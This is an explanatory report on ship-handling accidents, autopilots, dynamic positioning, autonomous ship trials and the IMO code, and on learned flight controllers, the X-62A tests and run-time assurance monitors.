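For the Key Bridge, the NTSB calculated about 0.0029 collapses a year, or one in roughly 340 years. The recommended limit for an important bridge is one in 10,000 years. The bridge's owner had never done the calculation, although the port's safety committee had discussed larger ships and the weakness of the piers since 2006. A helmsman, whether a person or a computer, can affect only P₁ and P₂. Stronger piers and barriers protect a bridge even when a ship has lost all control.

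The table gives a judgement on whether a much smaller ship would have avoided each of these accidents. The investigators did not test these judgements.

| Ship | What began the accident | Would a much smaller ship have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| CMA CGM Centaurus | A turn begun too fast, with no agreed plan | Probably, since smaller ships need less room to turn |
| CSCL Indian Ocean | A steering fault | No, but salvors could have refloated it more easily |
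| Ever Given | Disputed; strong wind and the handling of the ship probably both contributed | Perhaps, and it could not have blocked the canal |
| Dali | A loose wire that cut the power | It could still have hit the pier, but with less force |

### Do larger ships have more accidents?

To judge whether large ships are more dangerous, we need to know how many voyages or port calls ships of each size made, not just how many accidents they had. If ships over 300 metres long made 5 per cent of a port's calls and had 10 per cent of its accidents, their accident rate per call would be twice the average. If they made 20 per cent of the calls and had the same number of accidents, their rate would be half the average.

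The studies described here do not show whether the largest ships have more accidents per call than other ships. Gruenefeld and colleagues counted accident reports but not voyages, and the NTSB grouped bridge strikes by type of ship rather than by length.

Larger ships can have a higher accident rate per port call without having more accidents in total, because one ship carrying 20,000 containers can replace four that carry 5,000 each. The larger ship's rate could be up to four times as high before the total rose. But a single accident to it may do far more damage.

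Insurers worry mostly about that damage. Rahul Khanna, head of marine risk consulting at the insurer Allianz, told Weiss (2024) that shipping was becoming safer overall, but that the size of modern ships made rare accidents more catastrophic and harder to deal with. The long effort to free the CSCL Indian Ocean supports his second point. Accident investigators also worry about the margin for error. MAIB warned that container ships had grown rapidly while ports stayed largely the same, and the Canadian investigators raised a similar concern about berthing at Vancouver.

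Despite these warnings, most port calls by large container ships pass without a grounding. The Centaurus made nine port calls on each 49-day round trip, or about 67 a year. A hundred ships on that schedule would make nearly 17,000 calls in two and a half years. MAIB lists nine notable groundings of container ships worldwide from April 2015 to October 2017, a period of the same length. The list is not a full count and the number of ships is assumed, but even with ten times as many groundings, more than 99 per cent of those calls would have passed without one.

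A good safety record does not prove that the margins are wide. The Key Bridge stood for 47 years. Its yearly risk of collapse was nearly 30 times the recommended limit, but even if ships as large and numerous as today's had passed it for all 47 years, the calculated chance of a collapse would have been only about 13 per cent.

### What "too large" means for a ship

A ship can be too large for a channel, for the wind on a given day, or for a port's available tugs. Ports can measure these limits and turn them into rules, such as a maximum ship length for a bend or a maximum wind speed for ships with high stacks of containers. A better helmsman, human or automatic, can get closer to the limits but cannot remove them. For example, any ship will drift if the wind pushes harder than the rudder, thrusters and tugs combined.

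The claim that a ship is too large for people to control is much stronger. It would mean that a trained crew with a good plan, a clear view and working equipment still could not manage a manoeuvre that a computer could, using the same rudder, engine and tugs. A simulator could test this directly. The investigations described here did not compare crews with computers, but they give little reason to think the claim is true. At Jebel Ali, the marine pilot could have slowed down, used the tugs earlier or backed the ship in. On the CMA CGM Vasco de Gama, the crew and marine pilots also had the knowledge and equipment to do better.

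People still have trouble judging speed, distance and the progress of a turn on ships this large, and they probably make more mistakes when they are talking to six people at once. Better displays and clearer teamwork would address this. A computer could also help by predicting the ship's path and warning early that a turn will not fit in the space available, while a person continues to give the orders.

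## How much automation do large ships use, and would more help?

An autopilot steers a large ship for most of an ocean passage, and a helmsman takes over in ports and busy channels. Drilling ships and diving ships depend on computers much more, because they have to hold one position for days against wind and current. In trials and in regular service, computers have also chosen routes, avoided other ships and berthed ships of modest size while crews watched. More automation would mainly help people keep a lookout and judge manoeuvres, and would help much less when a ship has lost power or has too little thrust to counter the wind.

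### From the gyropilot to track control

An autopilot needs a heading signal. The gyrocompass supplied one by finding true north from the Earth's rotation. Elmer Sperry's company made gyrocompasses and in the early 1920s introduced a "gyropilot", which sailors nicknamed Metal Mike. It turned the rudder when the ship left its course and eased the rudder off before the ship was back on course.

In 1922 the engineer Nicolas Minorsky published a mathematical analysis of automatic steering. From watching helmsmen, he had noticed that they respond to the current error in heading, to errors that persist, and to how fast the ship is turning. He tested his system on the battleship New Mexico. Without a response to the rate of turn, the heading wandered by about 2 degrees either way. Adding that response cut the error to about a sixth of a degree, better than most helmsmen could manage. The US Navy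 did not adopt the system because crews disliked it.

Engineers now call this method PID control, for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose a 400-metre container ship at 12 knots should be heading 090 degrees but is heading 086. The error e is 4 degrees, and the autopilot sets the rudder angle δ, counted positive to starboard, to

δ = P·e + I·∫e dt − D·r

where r is the rate of turn to starboard and P, I and D are settings.

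With P equal to 1 and no other terms, the autopilot starts with 4 degrees of starboard rudder and reduces it as the error shrinks. The rudder is amidships when the heading reaches 090, but the ship is still turning. Nomoto's equation, with typical values for a ship of this length and speed, predicts that the ship will overshoot by 1.2 degrees about five minutes after the start, then weave from side to side by smaller and smaller amounts.

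The derivative term prevents this. Suppose it takes off 1.5 degrees of starboard rudder for each degree a minute that the ship is turning. After about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, the error is 2 degrees and the ship is turning at 1 degree a minute. The proportional term gives 2 degrees of starboard rudder and the derivative term takes off 1.5, which leaves half a degree. Nearly four minutes after the start, the total changes sign and the autopilot holds a little port rudder. The ship then settles on 090 with almost no overshoot.

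The integral term corrects for steady disturbances. Suppose a wind turns the bow to port as strongly as 2 degrees of port rudder would. The other two terms alone would leave the ship heading 088, because they hold the 2 degrees of starboard rudder needed to counter the wind only while the heading is 2 degrees off. The integral term adds up the error over time. If it contributes one degree of rudder for every degree of error that lasts ten minutes, it slowly builds up to the full 2 degrees, and the heading returns to 090.

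A heading autopilot cannot correct for a current that carries the whole ship sideways. In a one-knot cross-current, a ship that holds its heading perfectly can be a nautical mile off its track after an hour. Track control adds an outer loop that compares the ship's position, usually from satellites, with a planned line and adjusts the heading. Here, it would point a 12-knot ship about 5 degrees into the current. Many systems can also follow a planned curve through a turn.

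Track control fails if it is given the wrong position for the ship. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, because its satellite antenna had come loose and the autopilot had followed an estimated position for more than a day.

### When crews steer by hand

The SOLAS treaty requires that the crew be able to take over steering from the autopilot at once in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous situations. A qualified helmsman must then be available without delay. Crews must also test the manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering waters that need special care.

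Ships use a helmsman in traffic and in harbours for reasons other than steering accuracy. An ordinary autopilot cannot detect a fishing boat crossing the bow. In a port, a marine pilot may change the order every few seconds, and telling a helmsman is quicker than resetting a machine. The rudder also becomes less effective at low speed, so autopilot settings that suit the open sea may be wrong in a harbour. A helmsman already at the wheel soon notices when the ship stops responding.

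### Displays that show where the ship will be

A predictor display draws the ship's future outline on a chart. The simplest kind assumes that the present speed, sideways drift and rate of turn will continue. If a ship is moving at 6 knots and turning at 12 degrees a minute, the display shows that in three minutes it will be about 520 metres ahead and 170 metres to one side, with its heading changed by 36 degrees.

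That assumption fails at the start of a turn, when a prediction would be most useful. When the helmsman first puts the rudder over, the rate of turn is still zero, so a simple predictor draws a straight line. A predictor that uses the rudder angle and an equation such as Nomoto's would show the coming turn at once, but the equation needs the right values for that ship, its load and the depth of water.

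The portable units that many marine pilots carry often include a predictor. A unit with two satellite antennas set apart can measure the ship's heading as well as its position, so the pilot does not have to rely on the ship's instruments.

There is little evidence on how much these displays help. In Norrbin's simulator experiments, helmsmen found steering easier with a display of the rate of turn, but that display showed the ship's present motion, not a prediction. One marine pilot told Gruenefeld and colleagues that he had expected portable units to be useless and now would not want to work without one. Others disliked carrying a notebook computer around the bridge, and one wanted to use his portable unit hands-free. These opinions do not show how many metres of clearance a predictor gains or how many accidents it prevents. People may also fail to act on a display, as in the grounding of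 the Vasco de Gama.

Manufacturers are now adding computer vision to berthing aids. Bylett (2026), in *Orca AI brings a sharper eye to berthing*, reports that Orca AI and Samsung Heavy Industries launched one in October 2026. It is meant to keep the crew aware of the ship's surroundings from open water to port, but a person still decides what to do.

### Dynamic positioning

Some ships have to stay in one place without an anchor, for instance while drilling in deep water or supporting divers. A computer system called dynamic positioning keeps them there, and this is the clearest example of a ship task that relies on automatic control.

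In 1961 the crew of the drilling ship CUSS 1 kept it within 180 metres of a point above 3,500 metres of water by hand, steering four propellers while they watched radar and sonar. Later that year Shell launched the Eureka, which held its position automatically. Without control, a ship drifts and nothing brings it back, but it does not diverge exponentially from its position. Computers took over because the work requires precision for days on end and the use of several thrusters at once.

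A modern system measures position using several references, such as satellites, acoustic beacons on the seabed and a weighted wire whose angle shows how far the ship has moved. Gyrocompasses measure the heading, and other sensors measure the wind and the ship's rolling and pitching. The computer combines these readings with a model of the ship and filters out the motion from individual waves, which the thrusters cannot counter. It also responds to a change in the wind before that change moves the ship.

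The computer then works out the forwards force, sideways force and turning moment that the ship needs, and divides them among the thrusters. Suppose a wind pushes a ship sideways with 30 tonnes, at a point 8 metres ahead of its centre. The ship has one thruster 40 metres ahead of the centre and another 40 metres behind it. Their forces, F₁ and F₂, must satisfy

F₁ + F₂ = 30 and 40·F₁ − 40·F₂ = 30 × 8

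so the bow thruster has to push with 18 tonnes and the stern thruster with 12. If the bow thruster can produce only 15 tonnes, no program can hold both the position and the heading. The usual answer is to turn the ship's bow into the wind, which reduces the sideways force.

The IMO divides these systems into three classes, according to the failures they must survive.

| Class | What happens after a failure |
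|---|---|
| 1 | A single fault may cause the ship to lose position |
| 2 | The ship holds position after any single fault in an active part, such as a generator, thruster or computer |
| 3 | The ship also holds position if fire or flooding disables everything in any one compartment |

A ship can lose position by drifting off, when it has too little thrust, or by driving off, when bad data or a faulty command makes the thrusters push it the wrong way. If the ship in the example weighs 10,000 tonnes and the water that moves with it adds another 8,000, a force of 30 tonnes carries it about 30 metres in the first minute after the thrusters stop. Unlike the pilot of an unstable aircraft, the crew have time to switch to a joystick or control each thruster separately. A drilling crew can also disconnect from the well.

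Even so, the delay can be dangerous. In September 2012 the diving ship Bibby Topaz drifted off position in the North Sea after its positioning system failed, while two divers were working on the seabed. The umbilical supplying one diver with gas snapped, and he survived for about half an hour until his colleague reached him.

### Trials of automatic navigation and berthing

Dynamic positioning keeps a ship at a set position. Newer systems also determine where a ship should go. They use radar, cameras and other ships' broadcast positions to predict possible collisions, and change course or speed to avoid them.

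In 2022 a Japanese group tested the small container ship Suzaku in crowded waters between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. MarineLink (2022) reports that the automatic system was active for 99 per cent of the 40-hour voyage and made 107 manoeuvres to avoid other ships on the outward leg. The same year, the gas carrier Prism Courage crossed the Pacific, using automatic navigation for about half of its voyage. MarineLink's *LNG Carrier Sails from US to South Korea Using Autonomous Navigation* (2022) rates the system at Level 2, which means the crew stayed in charge.

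A larger ship made a similar crossing in 2025, from Oakland to Taiwan. According to Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* (2025), the company's system analysed the weather every three hours, and it gave 104 pieces of navigation guidance and made 224 automatic control movements, all without crew intervention. The Maritime Executive's *AI-Based Autonomous Navigation Guides Boxship During Pacific Crossing* (2025) names the ship as the Ever Max, which can carry 15,500 standard containers. The trial mainly aimed to save fuel and arrive on time, which is useful, but people already find large ships easiest to control in the open ocean.

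Japan has gone further with smaller ships, four of which had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels and entered commercial service by March 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes them as Level 4, meaning they can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The newest, the container ship Genbu, began regular service on 30 January. It can berth automatically, and The Nippon Foundation (2026) counts berthing among the most demanding parts of a voyage.

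"Level 4" ships can still have a crew aboard. Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* calls the Genbu's voyages semi-autonomous, with a crew monitoring the system. NYK (2026), whose group is one of the developers, explains that Japan inspects these ships in two steps and that people take part in every task at the first step.

| Ship | Size | Voyage | Share automated | People's part |
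|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzaku, 2022 | 749 gross tons | 790 km in heavy traffic | 99% of the time | Control for the remaining 1% |
| Prism Courage, 2022 | Carries 180,000 cubic metres of gas | United States to South Korea | About half | Crew in charge |
| Ever Max, 2025 | 160,000 tons deadweight | 10,000 km across the Pacific | No figure reported | No intervention, according to the maker |
| Genbu, 2026 | 135 metres, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo, in regular service | Whole voyage, under set conditions | Crew monitors |
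| Hokuren Maru No. 2, 2026 | 174 metres, 11,413 gross tons | 1,600 km round trip, with fog and fishing boats | Whole voyage, under set conditions | Crew aboard |

The sizes of the Japanese ships come from The Nippon Foundation (2026). The longest is less than half the length of the largest container ships, and a 400-metre ship of the same shape would weigh about 12 times as much. A ship that size would also need tugs, so a computer that berthed it would have to direct several other vessels or share the job with somebody who did, which none of these trials tested.

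Plans for the largest ships are more cautious. In June 2026 four companies agreed to study an "unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-ton-class ore carrier. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, most recent projects aim only to assist the bridge team.

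### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for such vessels, which it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The non-mandatory code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July. Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), these ships should meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code sets goals without numerical limits such as aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

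The owner must first define the ship's "operational envelope", which covers the places, weather, traffic and equipment faults in which it can operate safely. If the ship leaves that envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. If the fallback also fails, the crew or remote operators turn to a contingency plan. The ship must be able to drop its anchor automatically or by remote control in an emergency, and its power supply must support the fallback states.

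A human master is always responsible for the ship and may work from a control centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Navigation systems need an override that is simple, works immediately and does not depend on the system it replaces. Simulations cannot take the place of full-scale tests.

The code says operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", which raises a difficulty similar to the one Bainbridge described. An operator ashore may be responsible for several ships, and will rarely have had to steer any of them by hand. The code says operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation, but does not specify how much time is ample. It also calls for drills and for duties that keep people attentive, but only experience will show whether these are enough.

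A fallback state is also harder to design for a large ship in a channel than for a small one at sea. Stopping is reasonable in open water, but a 400-metre ship may not have room to stop in a channel.

The IMO wants to learn from early use before it makes the code binding. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group will begin planning this in December 2026. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, though its road map allows the 2032 date to change.

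### Which failures could automation prevent?

Automation helps most when a ship can avoid an accident but nobody makes the right decision in time, and least when the ship can't produce enough force to carry out the right decision.

| Failure | What automation could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a slow turn or a small boat | Watch continuously and correct the course or sound an alarm | Detect everything, especially close to the hull |
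| A turn begins too fast or too late | Predict the path and warn before the turn | Create room once the ship is committed |
| Blackout | Start spare generators and pumps within seconds | Move the rudder or propeller before power returns |
| Jammed rudder | Detect the fault at once, slow the ship and call for tugs | Steer normally with one propeller and no working rudder |
| Too little thrust in wind | Compare the forecast with the available thrust and advise waiting | Push harder than the thrusters and tugs can |
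| Wrong position or heading | Compare independent sensors | Find the truth if every sensor has the same error |

A warning before the turn might have saved the Centaurus, for example, but no steering computer could have saved the Dali.

Developers often argue more broadly that automation would reduce human error. The Nippon Foundation, which expects ships without crews to do this, attributes about 80 per cent of marine accidents to human error. Automation could prevent a smaller share than that. If it removed half of the accidents due to human error and affected no others, 60 of every 100 accidents would remain, plus any that the automation caused. "Human error" also covers poor maintenance, which better navigation does not address. Designers, programmers and remote operators make mistakes too.

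### The views of developers and marine pilots

Developers have reasons besides safety for automating ships. Japan's coastal crews are ageing and shrinking in number, and the Nippon Foundation wants autonomous navigation to account for half of the country's domestic shipping by 2040. Mitsuharu Matsuura, the president of the Japanese seamen's union, welcomed the project because it should reduce crews' workloads, though he also hoped that a new generation would go to sea. When the shipping company NYK (2025) announced a car carrier with autonomous navigation, it argued that larger ships and heavier traffic had made ship handling harder.

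Marine pilots agree that berthing has become harder, but not necessarily that a computer should take over. The pilots Gruenefeld and colleagues interviewed all liked new technology in general. They blamed the difficulty on small ports, the number of people who have to talk to each other, and having so much information that the important part is hard to find. Automatic steering alone would not solve any of these problems.

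Diegel, who runs a website for marine pilots and develops maritime software, questions in *Is the 26,000 TEU container vessel coming now?* (2020) whether ships should keep growing, because their weight, draught and wind area make existing harbours riskier. Kate Preston of the University of York argued on his site in February 2026 that researchers need to understand the complexity of pilotage before they add autonomy to it. The trials so far support her caution, since they have tested computers mostly on ocean passages and on ships much smaller than the ones pilots find hardest to berth.

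## Does a need for automatic stabilisation imply a need for autonomous or learned control?

A need for automatic stabilisation does not imply a need for autonomous or learned control. If an aircraft diverges too fast for a pilot to correct, a machine has to steady it, but a person can still decide where it goes and what it does there. The machine doesn't need to learn from data either, since a conventional control program held the X-29 steady in 1984. Learned programs have since flown fighters in mock combat, but the aircraft's ordinary flight controls remained available and a pilot aboard could switch the program off. Instability is a reason for caution about learned control, because it makes a controller's mistakes grow.

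### Where the argument holds

The argument for automation often takes this form:

1. People cannot stabilise this vehicle.
2. A machine can.
3. Therefore a machine should control it.

If "control" means stabilising, the conclusion follows for anyone who wants to operate the vehicle. Both premises were true of the X-29 over much of its speed range. But "control" can also mean choosing a route, deciding whether to land or selecting a target, and the premises don't establish who does those things better. To cover these decisions, the argument would also have to assume that whatever stabilises a vehicle must make them. That assumption is false, because in every piloted fly-by-wire fighter with an unstable airframe, a computer stabilises the aircraft while the pilot makes the decisions.

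The two jobs can be separated because one must be done much faster than the other. If a pilot at 500 knots takes two extra seconds to decide on a turn, the aircraft flies about 500 metres farther before turning. If the X-29's computers had stopped for two seconds at that speed, the aircraft would probably have broken up. Eraslan and colleagues suggest a similar division for emergencies, in which the pilot may be better at recognising what has gone wrong and the autopilot at acting quickly.

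A stabiliser does have a little authority over manoeuvres. It can recover the aircraft only from a limited error, so it has to hold back some of the pilot's commands.

Some decisions are also urgent for reasons unrelated to stability. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls it up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, and a pilot who has passed out in a hard turn cannot prevent it. This is a good case for automation, but it applies equally to stable aircraft.

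The use of weapons is further removed from the need for stabilisation. A faster program might win more fights, but whether it should choose a target depends on how reliably it identifies one, on the laws of war and on who is responsible for a mistake, not on how quickly the aircraft's nose diverges.

Very large ships usually do not need automatic stabilisation, because a trained helmsman can hold even an unstable tanker on course. Developers of autonomous ships therefore have to justify autonomy on other grounds, such as crew shortages and better lookout.

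### Fixed control laws and learned controllers

A conventional control law is a formula that engineers write down. The simplest one pushes back in proportion to the error x, with strength k. If we ignore delay, the error of a vehicle with an unstable pole p then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (p − k)·x

With a pole of 6 per second and a k of 9, the error halves every 0.23 seconds. The engineers can also calculate that the error would still shrink if the corrections were almost a third too weak. Real control laws have more terms, and their settings change with speed and height, but engineers can repeat the analysis for each flight condition.

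A learned controller is a function that a computer has adjusted to fit data or to earn a high score. It is usually a neural network, which may have thousands of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out commands, often in a simulator, and changes its numbers to make commands that worked well more likely. Nobody chooses the strength of the response, k, directly. It depends on the shape of the function, and it can be right in most situations but too weak in an unusual one. Engineers can test the situations they think of, but a network can behave unexpectedly between the test points or outside the range of its training data.

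This difference is one of degree. Once training has stopped, a network is a fixed function. Engineers can limit its output and, if the network is small enough, prove some of its properties mathematically. Conventional programs contain mistakes too, as the AFTI/F-16 showed. A network that keeps learning in flight is harder to approve, because after a few flights it is no longer the controller engineers tested.

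### Why instability makes mistakes costlier

Suppose a learned controller wrongly pushes an aircraft's nose up at 5 degrees per second for half a second. On a stable aircraft whose errors die away at a rate of 2 per second, the nose ends up 1.6 degrees too high and then returns by itself. On an unstable aircraft whose errors grow at a rate of 6 per second, the same mistake leaves the nose about 16 degrees too high. If full control can push the nose back at no more than 60 degrees per second, the unstable aircraft cannot recover once the error reaches 10 degrees.

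A response that is merely too weak can also be fatal. The stable aircraft would return to level flight even if the controller did nothing. On the unstable one, if a network had a k of 9 in most situations but 5.4 in a rare one, the error would grow in that rare situation. The growing error might then carry the aircraft into conditions that were even rarer in the training data, where the network is even less reliable.

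Eraslan and colleagues describe an adaptive autopilot, which adjusts its own settings in flight, for aircraft with damaged controls. If the aircraft is stable by itself, the errors stay bounded wherever they start. For an unstable aircraft, this is guaranteed only if the initial errors and settings lie within a limited region. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the aircraft that most need a stabiliser.

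### Flight tests before the X-62A

From 2006 to 2008, NASA flew a neural network on a piloted fighter, hoping it would help the aircraft cope with damage. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), when control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll. In 2009 NASA began another project, partly to find adaptive methods that were easier to understand and check.

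NASA's later Learn-to-Fly tests did include unstable aircraft. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flights of a small unmanned aircraft whose software modelled the aircraft in flight by adding small test movements to the commands. On some flights, the engineers made the aircraft unstable by feeding signals to spare control surfaces. In the fully automatic mode, the pilot on the ground had no control, but could switch at any time to a mode in which the stick moved the surfaces directly. This was a safe fallback because the instability was artificial. If the shape of the airframe had caused the instability, direct control could have been the most dangerous mode.

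Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning in flight on a Citation II, a business jet in the same certification class as airliners. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that kept learning during the flight. Pilots routinely fly the Citation by hand, so the tests show that such a program can work on a real aircraft, but not that it could be trusted with an unstable one.

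### The X-62A and later F-16s

The best-known tests used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. On 9 December 2022, two AI programs flew it less than two hours apart, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023). One team's program practised dogfights against simulated opponents, and the other's mainly did basic flying and navigation. The dogfighting team found no major problems but noticed some differences between real flight and its simulations. Such differences matter more on a highly unstable aircraft, which has little margin for them.

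In 2023 the X-62A flew real dogfights against a piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, it takes 1.1 seconds to cover 2,000 feet. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but never needed to during the dogfights.

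The AI did the job of a pilot rather than a stabiliser. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one neural network that engineers trained by reinforcement learning and ran in a simulation of the X-62A. It set the throttle, roll rate and load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). Singletary and colleagues explain that, on the real aircraft, lower layers of software convert roll and load-factor commands into movements of the elevators, ailerons and rudder.

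The test software also runs alongside the F-16's original flight-control computer and does not replace it, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022). The Air Current describes a safety system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the AI programs "completely unproven robots" but said every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

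Kohler's article calls this the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. That is misleading if "flight-critical" means that a failure would destroy the aircraft, because the F-16's own controls would keep the aircraft steady even if the AI failed completely.

Tests in 2026 gave the AI more to do but kept this arrangement. In April, an AI program on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its operators had set.

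In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The conversion did not change the aircraft's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit could take control with a switch.

One system comes closer to the stabilising loop. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes an adaptive program, tested on the X-62A, that corrects the behaviour of an existing conventional control law during flight but does not replace it. The company gives no figures for the improvement and plans to add more learning to the next version.

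### Run-time assurance

The X-62A's safety system is an example of run-time assurance, a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor tracks the aircraft while the unverified controller flies it, and a simpler backup takes over if the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the rule for switching between them.

Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because an aircraft can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid crossing them. For example, an aircraft diving 1,000 feet above its minimum height may need 1,500 feet to pull out. Singletary and colleagues solve this by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup took over immediately. They count the present state as safe only if the predicted path stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the backup can hold.

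Their system, Guardrails, also avoids an abrupt switch by blending the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, and β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. Suppose the margin is a height and β is 0.01 per foot. The backup then supplies 5 per cent of the command when the margin is 300 feet, half when it is 69 feet, and all of it when it is zero.

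Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot acting as the untrusted controller. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on load factor, height and position. Because the aircraft lagged slightly behind the commands, it exceeded a 4 g limit by a fraction of a g when the pilot pulled hard. It stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

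These results support run-time assurance for an aircraft's path, but not yet for its stability. To predict the path, Guardrails treats the aircraft as a moving point that follows commands for roll and load factor after a short lag. This works only if something else keeps the nose steady. There is also much more time to correct a path than to correct an instability. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a 180-degree turn takes about 37 seconds.

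### How early the monitor must act

For a learned controller that did the stabilising itself, the monitor would have a fraction of a second. Suppose the backup can recover from any pitch error up to 5 degrees. If the error doubles every T₂ seconds and the monitor takes d seconds to detect the problem and switch, it has to act by the time the error reaches

5 ÷ 2^(d/T₂) degrees

| What intervenes | Delay (seconds) | Latest error to act on, doubling time 0.12 seconds | Latest error to act on, doubling time 2 seconds |
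|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automatic monitor | 0.06 | 3.5 degrees | 4.9 degrees |
| Slow automatic monitor | 0.24 | 1.25 degrees | 4.6 degrees |
| Alert safety pilot | 1 | 0.016 degrees | 3.5 degrees |

All three could work when the doubling time is two seconds. When it is 0.12 seconds, a safety pilot is useless, and the slow monitor would keep disconnecting a working controller if ordinary gusts caused errors of 1.5 degrees.

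The table assumes that the faulty controller does nothing. If it instead pushes the nose the wrong way at 60 degrees per second, even the fast monitor has to act at about half a degree. Engineers can recover most of the lost margin by limiting how much the learned part can command. If it can push at only 6 degrees per second, the threshold rises to about 3.2 degrees.

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) follows this approach. A conventional control law stabilises the aircraft, and a learned program adds a correction of limited size. A separate filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The mathematical analysis shows how strong the conventional law must be for a given disturbance and error in the learned part. Because the actuators have limits, the guarantee again covers only a region around the desired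 motion.

A verified backup that can stabilise the aircraft already meets the need for automatic stabilisation without any learning. The case for adding a learned controller must then rest on other benefits, such as smoother handling, better control after damage, or less work for the engineers who tune the control laws. Those benefits could be real, particularly at steep angles where the airflow is hard to model, but the damage tests that NASA began in 2006 show that they are not guaranteed.

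### What the regulators allow

Neither the European nor the American regulator has finished rules that would let a manufacturer rely on a learned controller to keep an airliner stable. EASA, the European agency, is further along. It published guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and on 10 November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends it to maintain the current level of safety.

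EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation covers Level 1, in which AI assists people, and Level 2, in which people and AI systems collaborate (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the first proposal's general requirements to each area of aviation. More advanced automation is still under study, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which sets out EASA's plans up to 2027. A network that alone kept an unstable aircraft in the air would fit badly into either level, because no crew member could take over from it.

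The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. It favours starting with low-risk uses and moving to riskier ones as experience grows. Meanwhile, the ordinary rules apply, including the one-in-a-billion limit and the need to trace each software requirement to its code. A neural network has no particular lines of code for holding the nose steady in a gust, so a manufacturer would have to agree with the regulator on another kind of evidence.

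That is easier for a program that advises the crew, or one that a verified system can overrule. The military tests do not set a precedent for airliners, because the test aircraft carried specially trained pilots and no passengers, and had a conventional control system ready to take over.

### Designing out the need

The first premise of the argument, that people cannot stabilise the vehicle, is often true only because of designers' or owners' choices. They could choose a stable airframe, a smaller ship, a wider channel or more tugs instead. These alternatives also protect against failures that automation cannot correct. A wider channel, for example, gives a ship more room to drift after a blackout.

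The usual objection to choosing a stable design is that it sacrifices performance or money, but the strength of this objection depends on the vehicle. On a ten-tonne aircraft, an unstable layout might cut the drag caused by the wing's lift by nearly a fifth. If this drag makes up two fifths of the total in cruise, the aircraft saves at most about 7 per cent of its fuel. If fuel is a quarter of an airline's costs, the overall saving is less than 2 per cent. The airline could get part of that saving from an airframe that is only just stable, without having to prove that an automatic stabiliser will never fail.

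The fins that would steady a stealth aircraft, however, would also make it easier to detect by radar, so its designers have good reason to accept instability and fit a reliable stabiliser.

For ships, the cheapest alternative is often another tug. If the extra tug cost $10,000 per port call and the ship loaded or unloaded 5,000 containers, it would add $2 to the cost of moving each container. Limiting ship size costs more, because several smaller ships, each with its own crew, would have to replace each large one.

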